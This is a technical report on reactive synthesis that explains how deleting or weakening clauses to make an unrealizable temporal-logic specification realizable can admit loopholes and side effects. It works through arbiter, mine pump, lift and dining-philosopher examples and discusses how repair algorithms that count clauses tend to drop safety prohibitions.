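# Dropping Clauses to Make a Specification Realizable, and the Loopholes This Opens

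## What makes a specification realizable or unrealizable

In reactive synthesis, an engineer writes a logical specification of what a system must do, and an algorithm either builds a controller that satisfies it or proves that no such controller exists. Alonzo Church posed the problem in 1957, and researchers have since used synthesis to produce hardware circuits, robot controllers and the safety components that supervise learning agents. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (Ehlers, 2014) describes synthesis as turning the problem of designing the right system into the problem of designing the right specification.

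A specification can require so much that no controller can meet it. A common remedy is to delete or weaken requirements until some controller can. But engineers often add requirements to exclude unwanted behaviour, and removing them can allow that behaviour again.

### Clauses in temporal logic

A specification is a conjunction of clauses, usually in linear temporal logic (LTL). An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, an infinite sequence of steps that fixes the value of every variable at every step. The environment controls some of the variables (the inputs) and the system controls the others (the outputs). LTL adds these operators to ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "implies":

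- □p: p holds now and at every later step.
- ◇p: p holds now or at some later step.
- ○p: p holds at the next step.
- p U q: q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.
- p W q ("weak until"): as p U q, except that q may never come, in which case p must hold forever.

A guarantee is a clause the system must satisfy, such as □(r → ◇g), which means that every request r eventually gets a grant g. An assumption is a clause about the environment, such as □◇a, which means that the resource is available infinitely often. The specification has the form "assumptions imply guarantees", so if the environment breaks an assumption, the system no longer has to satisfy the guarantees.

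Safety clauses rule out bad events. For example, □(¬g1 ∨ ¬g2) forbids two simultaneous grants. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. Every violation of a safety clause shows up after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can undo it. Liveness clauses require good events. For example, ◇g requires that a grant eventually occurs. No finite stretch of behaviour violates ◇g, because the grant may still come.

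### Synthesis as a game

At each of infinitely many steps, the environment sets the inputs and the system sets the outputs. The system wins if the resulting trace satisfies the specification. In *Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting*, Brizzio, Cordy and colleagues (2023) define a strategy as a function σ: (2^X)⁺ → 2^Y that maps each finite history of inputs to an output, where X is the set of inputs and Y the set of outputs. A strategy wins if every infinite input sequence, combined with σ's outputs, satisfies the specification.

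A specification is satisfiable if at least one trace meets it. The pair □g and □¬g is unsatisfiable, so no system can meet it, whatever the environment does.

A specification is realizable if the system has a winning strategy, meaning a single controller that satisfies the specification whatever inputs the environment provides. Satisfiability requires only that some combination of inputs and outputs satisfies the specification, as if the system could choose the inputs too. When a specification is unrealizable, the environment has a winning strategy, called a counterstrategy, that makes every controller violate the specification.

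A third kind of failure, infeasibility, occurs in Markov decision processes (MDPs), where chance replaces the opponent. An MDP has states, actions, rewards and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. Constraints are infeasible when no policy for choosing actions meets them, for instance when every route to the goal has a higher risk of collision than the constraint allows. Unlike realizability, feasibility depends on the probabilities.

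Ordinary traffic rules can become unrealizable when a vehicle must also reach its destination. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi et al., 2023) cites two rules from Singapore's driving handbooks: keep a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle, and do not cross a solid double white line. If a badly parked car takes up most of a narrow lane, an autonomous vehicle cannot pass it without breaking one of these rules. It can obey both by staying where it is, but then it violates any liveness clause that requires it to arrive. The two rules and the liveness clause are satisfiable together, since the lane may be clear, but they are unrealizable if the environment can block the lane permanently.

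Deciding whether a specification is realizable can take a lot of computation. LTL synthesis is 2-EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case it takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) reports on the 1,586 specifications of the 2025 reactive synthesis competition. The competition's records list 458 as realizable, 419 as unrealizable, and the rest as unknown. Solving a specification means producing either a controller or an environment strategy that rules one out. The best dedicated tool solved 1,297, and the language model GPT-5.5, with a model checker feeding counterexamples back to it, solved 1,467. The competition's specifications aren't a representative sample of what engineers write, but unrealizable specifications are clearly not rare.

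### The arbiter

Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, work through a small specification that Brizzio and colleagues later reused for repair. An arbiter controls the access of two processes to a shared resource. The inputs are the requests r1 and r2 and a signal a, which is true when the resource is available. The outputs are the grants g1 and g2. There are no assumptions and three guarantees:

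- G1 = □(r1 → ◇g1)
- G2 = □(r2 → ◇g2)
- G3 = □(¬a → ¬g1 ∧ ¬g2)

Every request must eventually receive a grant, and the arbiter must grant nothing while the resource is unavailable. The specification is satisfiable because all the guarantees hold if the first process requests at every step, the second never does, the resource is always available, and the arbiter always grants g1.

The specification is nevertheless unrealizable. Suppose the environment sends r1 at step 0, sends no further requests, and keeps a false throughout. G3 then forbids both grants at every step. If the controller ever grants, it violates G3 at that step. If it never grants, the request stays unanswered and G1 fails over the infinite trace.

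G1 and G3 together are unrealizable even without G2, but each is realizable alone, so {G1, G3} is an unrealizable core. By symmetry, {G2, G3} is another. G1 and G2 do not conflict with each other, since nothing in this version forbids two grants at once. Any repair (a change that makes the specification realizable) has to resolve both cores.

The environment's strategy in this example does not depend on what the arbiter does. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, call such a counterstrategy unconditional and search for short ones because people can read them. In their example, the environment controls an integer x and the system controls an integer y. Whenever x is below 2, y must exceed 1 at the next step, and whenever x is at least 2, y must be smaller than x. If the environment plays 1 and then 2, y must be strictly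 between 1 and 2 at the second step, which is impossible for an integer.

A specification can be unrealizable even when every possible input sequence has an acceptable response. For example, □(g ↔ ○r) requires the system to grant exactly when a request will arrive at the next step. If the input sequence is known in advance, g can be chosen to match it. But no controller can guarantee a match, because the environment sets the next r after g is chosen and can give it the opposite value.

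Realizability also depends on the order of moves within a step. From here on, this report assumes Mealy semantics, in which the system sees the current input before it acts. Under Moore semantics, the system acts first. *Experimental Aspects of Synthesis* (2011) gives a simple example, □(r ↔ g), which is realizable under Mealy semantics because the system can copy the current r, but unrealizable under Moore semantics because it must choose g before seeing r. Every specification that is realizable under Moore semantics is also realizable under Mealy semantics, as *The Temporal Logic Synthesis Format TLSF v1.2* (2023) notes, but the converse is false.

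Kress-Gazit and Torfah let the system move first. The arbiter is unrealizable whichever player moves first, but under their order G3 prevents it from ever granting safely. The arbiter must commit to a grant before seeing a, and the environment can make the resource unavailable in that same step. Guaranteeing that the resource is available infinitely often would not help. Results about how to repair the arbiter therefore depend on who moves first.

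The arbiter's clauses are unrealizable against an adversary, but they can be feasible in an MDP. Suppose a is true with probability one half at each step, independently of everything else. Then a is true infinitely often with probability one, so an arbiter that serves waiting processes in turn whenever a is true meets all three guarantees with probability one.

### How guarantees use up controllers

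Adding an assumption can admit new controllers, because the system then has to meet its guarantees in fewer environments. Adding a guarantee can only remove controllers, and a guarantee that removes an exploit may also remove acceptable controllers. *Synthesizing Skeletons for Reactive Systems* (Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2018) builds an arbiter's specification clause by clause to show what each addition determines. The first clause is mutual exclusion, □(¬g1 ∨ ¬g2), which a controller that never grants anything satisfies. Adding ¬g1 ∧ ¬g2, which forbids grants at the first step, does not rule out that controller. Adding □(r1 → ○g1) does, but a controller that never serves the second process still satisfies the specification.

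Kress-Gazit and Torfah discuss a version that combines mutual exclusion with G1 and G2, so that neither process can starve. A controller can satisfy this version by alternating between g1 and g2 forever and ignoring the requests. A designer would probably not want an arbiter that grants access nobody requested. Kress-Gazit and Torfah suggest strengthening the response clauses to □(r1 ↔ ◇g1) and □(r2 ↔ ◇g2), which ties grants to requests.

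As written, that change rules out every arbiter, not just the silly one it was meant to exclude. Suppose r1 is false at step 0 and true at step 1. The clause at step 0 then forbids g1 forever, while the clause at step 1 requires it. No controller can satisfy both, whichever side moves first.

A more careful clause is (¬g1 W r1) ∧ □(g1 → ○(¬g1 W r1)), with the same for the second process. It forbids a grant before the first request and, after each grant, forbids another until a new request arrives. An arbiter that tracks waiting processes and serves them in turn satisfies this clause along with all the others. So a conflict between clauses sometimes comes from clumsy wording, and a better formula removes it without giving up any intended behavior. But wording is not always the cause. If G3 is added to this improved specification, the environment can again win by withholding the resource.

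Engineers regularly write unrealizable specifications. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) is a case study in a fragment of LTL that permits much faster synthesis. Adding a feature there made the specification unrealizable in many cases, often because the developers had forgotten to list an alternative in a safety clause. Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013), in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, observe that first drafts are often both incomplete and unrealizable. Such a draft already constrains too little in some situations before anyone weakens a clause. Weakening a clause means replacing it with one that permits everything the old clause did and more, and deleting it is the extreme case.

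### What a synthesis tool reports

When a specification requires too much, synthesis fails, so the engineer knows that something is wrong. The tools accompanying the specification language *Spectra* (2019) then report unrealizability. On request, they also highlight an unrealizable core in the text and compute a counterstrategy that the engineer can play against. For one variant of the forklift, however, the tool generated code for exploring the counterstrategy that was too large to compile.

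If the specification requires too little, synthesis succeeds. Finkbeiner and Torfah point out that the algorithm is free to settle every choice the specification leaves open, and that the user cannot tell from the controller which parts the specification forced. Even if one controller behaves well, the next run on the same specification may settle the open choices differently. Their remedy is the skeleton, a state machine that marks each output as true, false or open. The skeleton shows which choices are open but not whether leaving them open is dangerous, because, as Kress-Gazit and Torfah note, completeness depends on what the designer intended and has no formal definition.

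Evidence from program verification, where the task is to prove that code meets a specification, suggests that the silent error is common. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), Ma, Mikek and colleagues had the language model Claude Opus 4.8 write formal specifications for real software issues and then verify its own fixes against them. Only 56% of the specifications passed an adversarial audit. The others usually constrained only part of the required behaviour. As in synthesis, code can satisfy such a specification and still get the omitted behaviour wrong.

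This asymmetry makes dropping clauses risky. Deleting a guarantee can turn an error that the tool reports into one that it may not report. A loophole is behaviour that the repaired specification permits but its author would reject. A side effect is a change to the world that the task did not require and no remaining clause mentions. If the autonomous vehicle passes the badly parked car by driving over a flower bed on the kerb side, it may well keep its metre of clearance and stay off the white line. The ruined flower bed is a side effect, and the manoeuvre is also a loophole because the author of the rules is unlikely to approve of it.

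A shield replaces a learning agent's action when that action would break the specification. Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shield from the safety clauses and a simplified model of the environment, by solving the game in advance. The shield has to act while it can still prevent a violation. For example, a car heading for a cliff must brake while it still has room to stop. If the environment can force a violation from the start, no such shield exists, which is one reason people repair specifications before training. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, repair specifications during operation. One of their examples is a pump that must keep a mine from flooding without running in methane. Their shield keeps the liveness goals achievable but does not force the agent to pursue them.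 Shields are designed to interfere as little as possible, so the agent can take whichever action earns the most reward wherever the specification leaves a choice open.

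## What a deleted or weakened guarantee newly permits

When deleting a guarantee makes an unrealizable specification realizable, every controller that satisfies the new specification violates the deleted guarantee on some input sequence, because no controller satisfied the original.

Let c be the deleted clause and R the remaining clauses, where R is realizable but R and c together are not. Any controller that realizes R must violate c on at least one input sequence, because otherwise it would realize R and c together.

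If the engineer replaces c with another clause, any controller that wins for R plus the replacement also wins for R, so it still violates c in some execution. At least one such violation occurs while the environment satisfies its assumptions, because a controller that kept c whenever the assumptions held would win for the original specification, which is unrealizable.

If a repair deletes several guarantees and restoring any one of them would make the specification unrealizable again, the proof applies to each separately. Deleting G1 and G2 from the arbiter specification leaves only G3, and restoring either one brings back an unrealizable core. Every arbiter that satisfies G3 therefore violates G1 on some input sequence and G2 on some input sequence.

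The proof shows only that each controller has at least one bad input sequence, which may be very unlikely. The repaired specification permits both a controller that breaks the clause only after the resource has been unavailable for a million steps and one that breaks it all the time.

### Avoidable violations

An avoidable violation is a breach of a dropped clause in a situation where the controller could still have kept it. The mine pump gives a clear example. The inputs are highwater and methane, the output is pump, and two guarantees matter:

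- P1 = □(highwater → pump)
- P2 = □(methane → ¬pump)

*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) begins with a realizable specification that assumes high water and methane never occur together. Then the sensors report both at once. Without the assumption, the specification is unrealizable, and deleting either P1 or P2 makes it realizable again.

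Suppose the engineer deletes P1. At a step with both high water and methane, a controller that obeys P2 must leave the pump off, so it cannot avoid breaching P1. At a step with high water and no methane, it could satisfy both clauses by running the pump, so leaving the pump off is an avoidable breach. The controller that Georgescu and colleagues obtained after this deletion keeps the pump off permanently, so it breaches P1 in both ways.

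For clauses such as G1 that concern the whole future, excusable violations must be defined over whole input sequences. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) calls a strategy remorsefree if it satisfies the specification on every input sequence on which any other strategy would have satisfied it. *Synthesizing Dominant Strategies for Liveness (Full Version)* (2022) uses the term "dominant" for the same idea. A violation is excusable only if no other strategy would have done better in the same situation. A strategy that is remorsefree for R and c together breaks c only on input sequences where no strategy could have satisfied both.

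This definition is too lenient for clauses like P1. Once high water and methane have occurred together, no strategy can satisfy both guarantees on that sequence, so the definition also excuses a controller that leaves the pump off in every later flood. Judging each step separately makes more sense for a clause that applies separately at each step.

Sometimes no controller can prevent every avoidable violation, because it would have to know future inputs. *What You Really Need To Know About Your Neighbor* (2016) gives an example with two cars driving side by side. The controlled car should keep its speed if the other car will change speed at some point, but accelerate at the first step if the other car never will. Whichever it chooses, there is a future in which the other choice would have met the specification.

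The arbiter without G3 has the same problem. Suppose process 1 makes the only request, at step 0, and the resource stays unavailable. G1 forces the controller to grant at some step t, which breaches G3. Now suppose the environment does the same up to step t but makes the resource available at step t + 1. The controller has received the same inputs, so it grants at t again. This time the breach was avoidable, because waiting one more step would have satisfied all three guarantees.

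If requests instead had to receive a grant within ten steps, the controller could wait for the resource and grant without it only at the last permitted step, if the resource had been unavailable throughout. It would then breach G3 only when a breach was unavoidable.

### Ways to weaken a clause

The common ways to weaken a clause differ in what they add to the permitted behaviour.

- Deletion adds everything the remaining clauses allow.
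- An exception changes □(p → q) to □(p ∧ ¬e → q). While e holds, the controller no longer has to provide q.
- An alternative changes □(p → q) to □(p → q ∨ s). The controller may choose s every time, even when q is possible.
- Changing p U q to p W q adds exactly the traces on which p holds forever and q never comes. For example, □(r1 → (¬g2 U g1)) makes process 2 wait until process 1 has had its grant. With W in place of U, an arbiter that never grants anything satisfies the clause.
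- A longer deadline adds late responses. Removing the deadline altogether, by changing □(p → q) to □(p → ◇q), adds responses that are late by any finite amount.

An exception can be precise enough to permit no avoidable violations. Georgescu and colleagues replace P1 with □(highwater ∧ ¬methane → pump), which is realizable together with P2. A controller that satisfies both breaks the original P1 only when high water and methane coincide.

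Exceptions can also be too broad. Andrew (2025), in *Weakening Goals in Logical Specifications*, describes a four-rotor drone that should be able to land in high or low wind. After one rotor fails, it can land only in low wind. His algorithm repeatedly adds counterexamples to the property until the property holds, producing "if the wind is low, the drone can land". The counterexample also included the rotor failure, but the algorithm removes variables that the property does not mention. That omission is harmless when the aim is to describe the damaged drone. If an engineer used the result as a clause for synthesizing controllers, however, the clause would no longer require even an undamaged drone to be able to land in high wind.

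It also matters whether the controller can trigger the exception itself. Methane is an input, so the pump controller cannot create methane to avoid having to pump. If the exception depends on an output, the controller can trigger it at any time by setting that output.

Extending a deadline can make a specification realizable while permitting only slightly worse behavior. Suppose an arbiter must answer every request in the same step and may never grant both processes at once. It cannot do this when both processes request at the same time. Allowing one extra step, with □(r1 → g1 ∨ ○g1) and the same for process 2, makes the specification realizable, since the arbiter can alternate between the processes. But it also lets the arbiter make a process wait a step even when the other process has not requested the resource.

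Removing a deadline altogether is much riskier for a safety clause. Without its deadline, P2 becomes □(methane → ◇¬pump), so the pump may run in methane for an hour as long as it eventually stops. No finite log of the pump's behaviour could prove a violation.

### Replacing the availability clause with mutual exclusion

Brizzio and colleagues present a repair of the arbiter that keeps G1 and G2 and replaces G3 with mutual exclusion, □¬(g1 ∧ g2). They credit the idea to Kress-Gazit and Torfah, but Kress-Gazit and Torfah use the resulting three clauses as an example of an incomplete specification. Georgescu and colleagues reach the same three clauses by deletion. Their arbiter already includes mutual exclusion, and when the assumption that the resource is always available fails, their removal procedure deletes that assumption and G3.

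The repair drops G3's protection and adds a different one, mutual exclusion. Strictly speaking, this doesn't weaken G3, because mutual exclusion forbids two simultaneous grants even while the resource is available, which G3 allows.

The alternating arbiter from the previous section, which ignores its inputs, satisfies the repaired specification. Let it grant g1 at even steps and g2 at odd steps. Suppose process 1 requests once, process 2 never requests, and the resource is available only at odd steps:

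| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | true | false | false | false |
| r2 | false | false | false | false |
| a | false | true | false | true |
| g1 | true | false | true | false |
| g2 | false | true | false | true |

If this pattern continues, process 1 receives grants only when the resource is unavailable, and whenever it is available, process 2 receives grants it never requested. G1 holds on the trace, although process 1 never gets to use the resource. The arbiter could have avoided the breaches of G3 by waiting until step 1 to grant g1.

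The signal a no longer appears in any clause. In the version that Georgescu and colleagues use, a third party can lock the arbiter by switching a off. After the repair, a correct controller may ignore the lock. They object to an earlier repair method because it also deleted G3 and let the controller disregard a signal that it could still observe.

### Letting one process wait while the other is served

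Kress-Gazit and Torfah also suggest keeping G3 and relaxing the two response clauses:

- □(r1 → ((¬a ∨ g2) W g1))
- □(r2 → ((¬a ∨ g1) W g2))

They explain that the arbiter must then answer each request as soon as a becomes true. The formulas require less than that. Take the controller that sets g2 equal to a at every step and always keeps g1 false. It satisfies the whole specification and never serves process 1. The derivation is this report's own:

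- G3 holds because both grants are false whenever a is false.
- The relaxed clause for process 1 holds because ¬a ∨ g2 is true at every step. If a is false, ¬a is true, and if a is true, so is g2. Weak until does not require g1 ever to occur.
- The relaxed clause for process 2 holds because, after a request, either a stays false forever or g2 occurs at the first step at which a is true. Until then, ¬a holds.

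Suppose process 1 requests at every step, process 2 never requests, and the resource is always available. The controller grants g2 forever. It could have served process 1 at any step, so the violation of G1 is avoidable. Adding mutual exclusion would not prevent this, because g1 is never true.

The loophole comes from the "∨ g2", which makes the exception depend on an output. Without it, the clause for process 1 becomes □(r1 → (¬a W g1)), which requires a grant no later than the first step at which the resource is available. Together with G3 and the matching clause for process 2, this is realizable because the arbiter can grant both processes whenever a is true. A controller that satisfies these clauses violates G1 only if the resource never becomes available after a request, and in that case no controller could satisfy both G1 and G3.

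This tighter repair fails if the arbiter must also guarantee mutual exclusion, because two simultaneous requests with the resource available would require two simultaneous grants. The "∨ g2" solves this by letting process 1 wait while process 2 has a turn, but it doesn't limit the number of turns or require process 2 to have requested them.

Like the replacement of G3, this relaxation also forbids some behavior that the original clause allows. The original G1 lets the arbiter sit idle for a while when the resource is available and a request is waiting, but the relaxed clause does not. The relaxation also makes the specification realizable only if the arbiter sees the value of a before it grants. Under the order of moves that Kress-Gazit and Torfah adopt, the environment can make the resource unavailable whenever the arbiter grants, which breaks G3. Whenever the arbiter grants nothing, the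 environment can send r1 and make the resource available, which breaks the relaxed clause. The relaxed specification is therefore still unrealizable in their setting.

### What the synthesis tool fills in

These bad controllers are permitted, but a tool might never produce them. Which controller it returns depends on how it searches.

Kress-Gazit and Torfah compare the alternating arbiter, which makes unrequested grants, with a second arbiter that satisfies the same three clauses. The second one grants on request and serves process 1 first when both processes request. That priority and the absence of grants in the initial state come from the tool, because the specification doesn't determine either.

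A search for small controllers favours unrequested grants. Kress-Gazit and Torfah describe bounded synthesis, which raises the limit on the number of states until it finds a controller, and so returns one of minimal size. A one-state arbiter cannot satisfy the specification, because it would always respond in the same way when both processes keep requesting, and one of them would starve. Two states are enough to alternate grants between the processes. An arbiter that grants only on request needs at least three, to distinguish between nobody waiting, only process 1 waiting and only process 2 waiting. Bounded synthesis therefore returns a two-state controller, which must issue some unrequested grants.

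Checking the result for arbitrary choices can also mislead. An output value in some state is covered if changing it would violate the specification. In the arbiter that responds to requests, the initial value of g1 is not covered, because the arbiter could have granted at once. In the alternating arbiter, g1 is covered, because changing it to false would leave process 1 with no grants. By this measure, the alternating arbiter looks better justified, even though it is the worse one. Coverage measures whether a value matters to the specification, but it doesn't show whether anyone wanted that value.

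When P1 was deleted from the mine pump specification, the tool produced a controller that always kept the pump off, and when P2 was deleted, it produced one that always kept the pump on. A constant output is enough to satisfy whichever of the two clauses remains, though controllers that respond to the sensors would also have satisfied the reduced specifications.

### What a clause protects without mentioning it

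P2 exists to prevent explosions, but it is also the only clause that requires the pump to stop once it has started. Without it, Georgescu and colleagues obtained a controller that runs the pump continuously, even when there is neither high water nor methane. This wastes electricity and may cause the pump to wear out or run dry. A reviewer who asked only whether the mine could tolerate running the pump in methane would miss these problems, because they have nothing to do with explosions.

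A clause c protects a property φ if R and c together imply φ but R alone does not. In the mine, φ could be "if methane keeps occurring, the pump keeps getting breaks". P2 already implied this, so nobody needed to write it down. Deleting P2 removes both φ and the ban on pumping when methane is present, and neither appears in the remaining clauses.

A strict specification can leave more requirements unstated than a loose one. If its clauses already rule out some unwanted behaviour, no failed test or bad controller prompts the author to forbid that behaviour explicitly. The omission shows up only after a repair removes or weakens those clauses, when the engineer is focused on the conflict the repair was meant to resolve.

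The arbiter's G3 may also protect things in this way. Suppose a technician switches a off to replace a memory module. While G3 holds, no process can write to the module during the replacement. No clause covers technicians or damaged data, so once G3 is deleted, a controller can corrupt the data without violating the specification. This is a side effect in the sense used earlier, and it would occur even if the engineer had good reason to think that granting access to an unavailable resource merely wasted time.

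### When weakening costs nothing

Weakening a clause is not always a loss, because many clauses are stricter than their designers intended. Georgescu and colleagues note that an invariant may require an immediate response where an eventual one would do, so they let their algorithm convert the first into the second. If a designer wrote "grant in the same step" but would have been happy with a grant in the next, allowing the extra step corrects the specification, and the behaviours it newly permits were already acceptable.

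In other cases the author wanted the old clause, but no controller could always satisfy it alongside the others. The pump should keep the mine from flooding, but when water and methane rise together, a controller cannot both pump and avoid pumping. If P2 has to stay, the exception to P1 gives up only behavior that was already impossible.

The reply is right about some repairs, but whether it holds for a particular one depends on the traces that satisfy the new clause and violate the old one. For the exception to P1, given P2, these are traces where the pump is off while high water and methane coincide. For the deletion of P1, they include every trace where the pump stays off during high water with no methane. An author could therefore accept the exception and reject the deletion.

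This judgment requires more than logic. Georgescu and colleagues give the example of two clauses, □(a → ○c) and □(b → ○¬c), of which a repair can keep only one. The symbols alone give no reason to prefer either. But if a means high water, b means methane and c means that the pump runs, keeping the second clause is clearly better because it prevents an explosion. Brizzio and colleagues likewise expect a domain expert to review the repairs their tool proposes.

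Andrew lets the author supply some of this knowledge in advance. The author states a critical property along with the desired property, and the algorithm may not weaken the desired property beyond the critical one. For the mine pump, the critical version of P1 could be the clause with the methane exception, which would rule out deletion. The author still has to know which critical property to state. In the drone example, Andrew sets the critical property to "true" for demonstration, which allows any weakening, including deletion.

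## How repair algorithms choose which clause to drop

Most repair algorithms don't need such a statement from the author. They look for the smallest change that makes the specification realizable, so the clause they drop depends on how they measure the size of a change.

### Finding the clauses that conflict

Since adding a guarantee can only rule out controllers, an algorithm can find an unrealizable core with realizability checks alone. The simplest version goes through the guarantees once, removing each in turn and checking the remaining ones. If they are still unrealizable, the guarantee stays out; otherwise it goes back in. The guarantees left at the end form a core.

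On the arbiter, the algorithm might first remove G1. G2 and G3 are still unrealizable together, so G1 stays out. Removing G2 as well would leave only G3, which is realizable, so the algorithm keeps G2. It also keeps G3, because G2 alone is realizable, and the core is {G2, G3}. If the algorithm had started by removing G2, it would have found {G1, G3} instead.

Each check can be slow, so faster methods remove many guarantees at once. Delta debugging splits the guarantees into two halves and checks whether either half is unrealizable alone. If one is, the algorithm discards the other half. If neither is, it tries smaller groups. Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem found in *Debugging Formal Specifications* that this is much faster than removing guarantees one at a time. Maoz and Shalom present a faster algorithm in *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* for GR(1), a fragment of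 LTL that permits fast synthesis. Their algorithm discards liveness clauses first, because checks usually run faster without them. On student specifications where delta debugging needed more than ten seconds, it typically took at most about 6% as long as delta debugging.

A single core shows one conflict, and a specification often has several. Maoz and Shalom examined 40 unrealizable specifications that students had written for Lego robots. Of these, 28 had more than one core, and four had at least 100.

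To find all the cores, their algorithm starts from one core and removes each of its clauses from the full specification, one at a time. If the remaining clauses are realizable, the removed clause belongs to every core. If they are still unrealizable, they contain another core, which the algorithm then searches for. For the arbiter, suppose the algorithm starts from the core {G2, G3}. Removing G3 leaves G1 and G2, which are realizable together, so G3 belongs to every core. Removing G2 leaves the other core, {G1, G3}.

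### From cores to correction sets

A repair has to break every core. Könighofer and colleagues compute the ways to do this with model-based diagnosis, a method engineers first developed for faulty physical systems. When a machine malfunctions, a conflict is a set of components that cannot all be working normally, and a diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would explain the behaviour. Könighofer and colleagues treat each guarantee as a component and each unrealizable set of guarantees as a conflict.

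A diagnosis is a minimal correction set, which is a set of guarantees whose removal makes the rest of the specification realizable, where removing only some of them does not. The minimal correction sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the cores, where a hitting set contains at least one guarantee from every core. If the deleted guarantees include none from some core, that core remains and the specification stays unrealizable. If they include at least one from every core, no core remains, so the specification is realizable.

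The arbiter's cores are {G1, G3} and {G2, G3}. G3 is in both cores, so {G3} is a hitting set by itself. Any hitting set without G3 must contain both G1 and G2. The minimal correction sets are therefore {G3} and {G1, G2}, and the smallest repair deletes only G3, the safety clause.

Correction sets also constrain repairs that weaken clauses instead of deleting them. If weakening some clauses makes a specification realizable, deleting those clauses does too, so any such repair must change every clause in at least one minimal correction set. Könighofer and colleagues intend diagnoses to show engineers where they might weaken the specification.

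The algorithm they use returns small diagnoses before large ones. They note that engineers often stop it before it finishes, and that this loses only the less likely explanations, because a smaller set of faults is generally more likely than a larger one. This reasoning is sound for a machine whose parts fail independently. If each of the arbiter's clauses independently had a 0.1 probability of being wrong, it would be nine times as likely that only G3 was wrong as that only G1 and G2 were.

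But the clauses of a specification are not independent in this way. G1 and G2 are the same sentence written for two processes, so an author who forgot that the resource might never become available would have made the same mistake in both. The algorithm counts this as two faults. There may also be no mistake in any of the clauses.

### One safety clause against many goals

The bias grows with the number of processes. Suppose an arbiter serves n processes, and its specification has a response clause □(ri → ◇gi) for each process i and one availability clause that forbids all grants while the resource is unavailable. Each response clause forms a core with the availability clause, and these are the only cores. The minimal correction sets are therefore the availability clause alone and the set of all n response clauses. With ten processes, removing the availability clause takes one deletion and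 keeping it takes ten. Under the same assumption of independent faults, a fault in the availability clause alone would be about 387 million times as likely as faults in just the ten response clauses.

The repair from the previous section that permits no avoidable violations requires the arbiter to answer each request by the first step at which the resource is available. This repair changes all n response clauses, while deleting the availability clause changes only one clause. An algorithm that ranks repairs by how few clauses they change therefore prefers the deletion whenever there are two or more processes.

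Könighofer and colleagues give an example with the same structure. A controller decides when two hungry philosophers may eat. They may not eat at the same time, and neither may starve. In a simulation, the controller lets one of them eat poisoned food, so the user adds a clause that forbids eating if the food is always poisoned. This makes the specification unrealizable, because a philosopher can be hungry forever while all the food is poisoned. The new clause forms a core with each of the two clauses against starvation, so the smallest correction set contains only the new clause. Deleting it restores the original specification, which allows the behaviour the user wanted to rule out.

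Instead of this deletion, Könighofer and colleagues suggest weakening the two starvation clauses so that they no longer apply when the food is poisoned. That repair is clearly better, even though it changes two clauses instead of one.

A lift specification that Maoz and Shalom analyse follows the same pattern with more cores. The lift serves three floors and starts at the first. It must eventually answer every request and visit every floor infinitely often, but it must not move up when there are no requests. If nobody ever calls it, it can never reach the upper floors. The specification has six cores, and the ban on moving up without a request is the only clause in all six, so any repair that changes a single clause must change that one.

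The six cores also determine the best alternative, which is the only two-clause correction set that keeps the ban. It drops the requirements to visit the second and third floors infinitely often. Passengers lose nothing, because the lift must still answer every request. They would probably prefer this repair to a lift that runs up and down an empty building, but it drops two clauses instead of one.

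The count is biased against whichever clause takes part in the most conflicts, whether or not it is a safety clause. If the mine pump had to stay off when methane was present, during maintenance and during power shortages, with a separate clause for each, the duty to pump in high water would conflict with all three, and the smallest repair would delete that duty. General prohibitions often have the most conflicts, though, because they apply to every goal of the system.

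In the original mine pump specification, the only core is {P1, P2}. The correction sets {P1} and {P2} each contain one clause, so their size gives no basis for choosing between the risk of flooding and the risk of explosion.

The count also depends on how the author divides the specification into clauses, even though the division doesn't change which controllers are acceptable. G3 is equivalent to two clauses, □(¬a → ¬g1) and □(¬a → ¬g2). If the author writes them separately, each conflicts with only one response clause. There are then four minimal correction sets, each with two clauses, and deleting the whole availability requirement removes as many clauses as deleting both response clauses. If the author joins G1 and G2 into one clause and leaves G3 whole, each of the two correction sets contains one clause.

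### Counting conditions in an automaton

Kim, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan (2014), in *On the Minimal Revision Problem of Specification Automata*, count individual conditions rather than whole clauses. They study robot planning in which the robot chooses every move and no environment works against it. A finite state machine describes where the robot can go, and a specification automaton describes which infinite sequences of places count as success. Planning fails if no path through the state machine satisfies the automaton.

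Each transition of the automaton carries a formula made of literals. For example, the formula π1 ∧ ¬π2 has the literals π1 and ¬π2, and it means that the robot must be in region 1 and outside region 2 to take the transition. A revision may delete literals from transitions, which makes them easier to take. It may not add states, change which states are accepting, or connect states that had no transition between them. The distance between the old and new automata is the number of deleted literals. The Minimal Revision Problem is to find, among the revisions that make some path succeed, one with the smallest distance.

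The robot may use the same transition of the automaton many times, but a literal needs to be deleted from it only once. The weight of each step in a path therefore depends on which literals were already deleted for earlier steps. Kim and colleagues prove that this dependence makes the problem NP-complete, so an efficient exact algorithm is unlikely to exist. If every step had a fixed weight, this would be an ordinary shortest-path problem, which Dijkstra's algorithm would solve quickly.

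One heuristic adapts Dijkstra's algorithm. For each node in the combined graph of robot and specification, it stores one set of literals whose deletion makes the node reachable, and it replaces that set only when it finds a smaller one. It first finds a path to an accepting state and then a loop back to that state, because the run has to continue forever.

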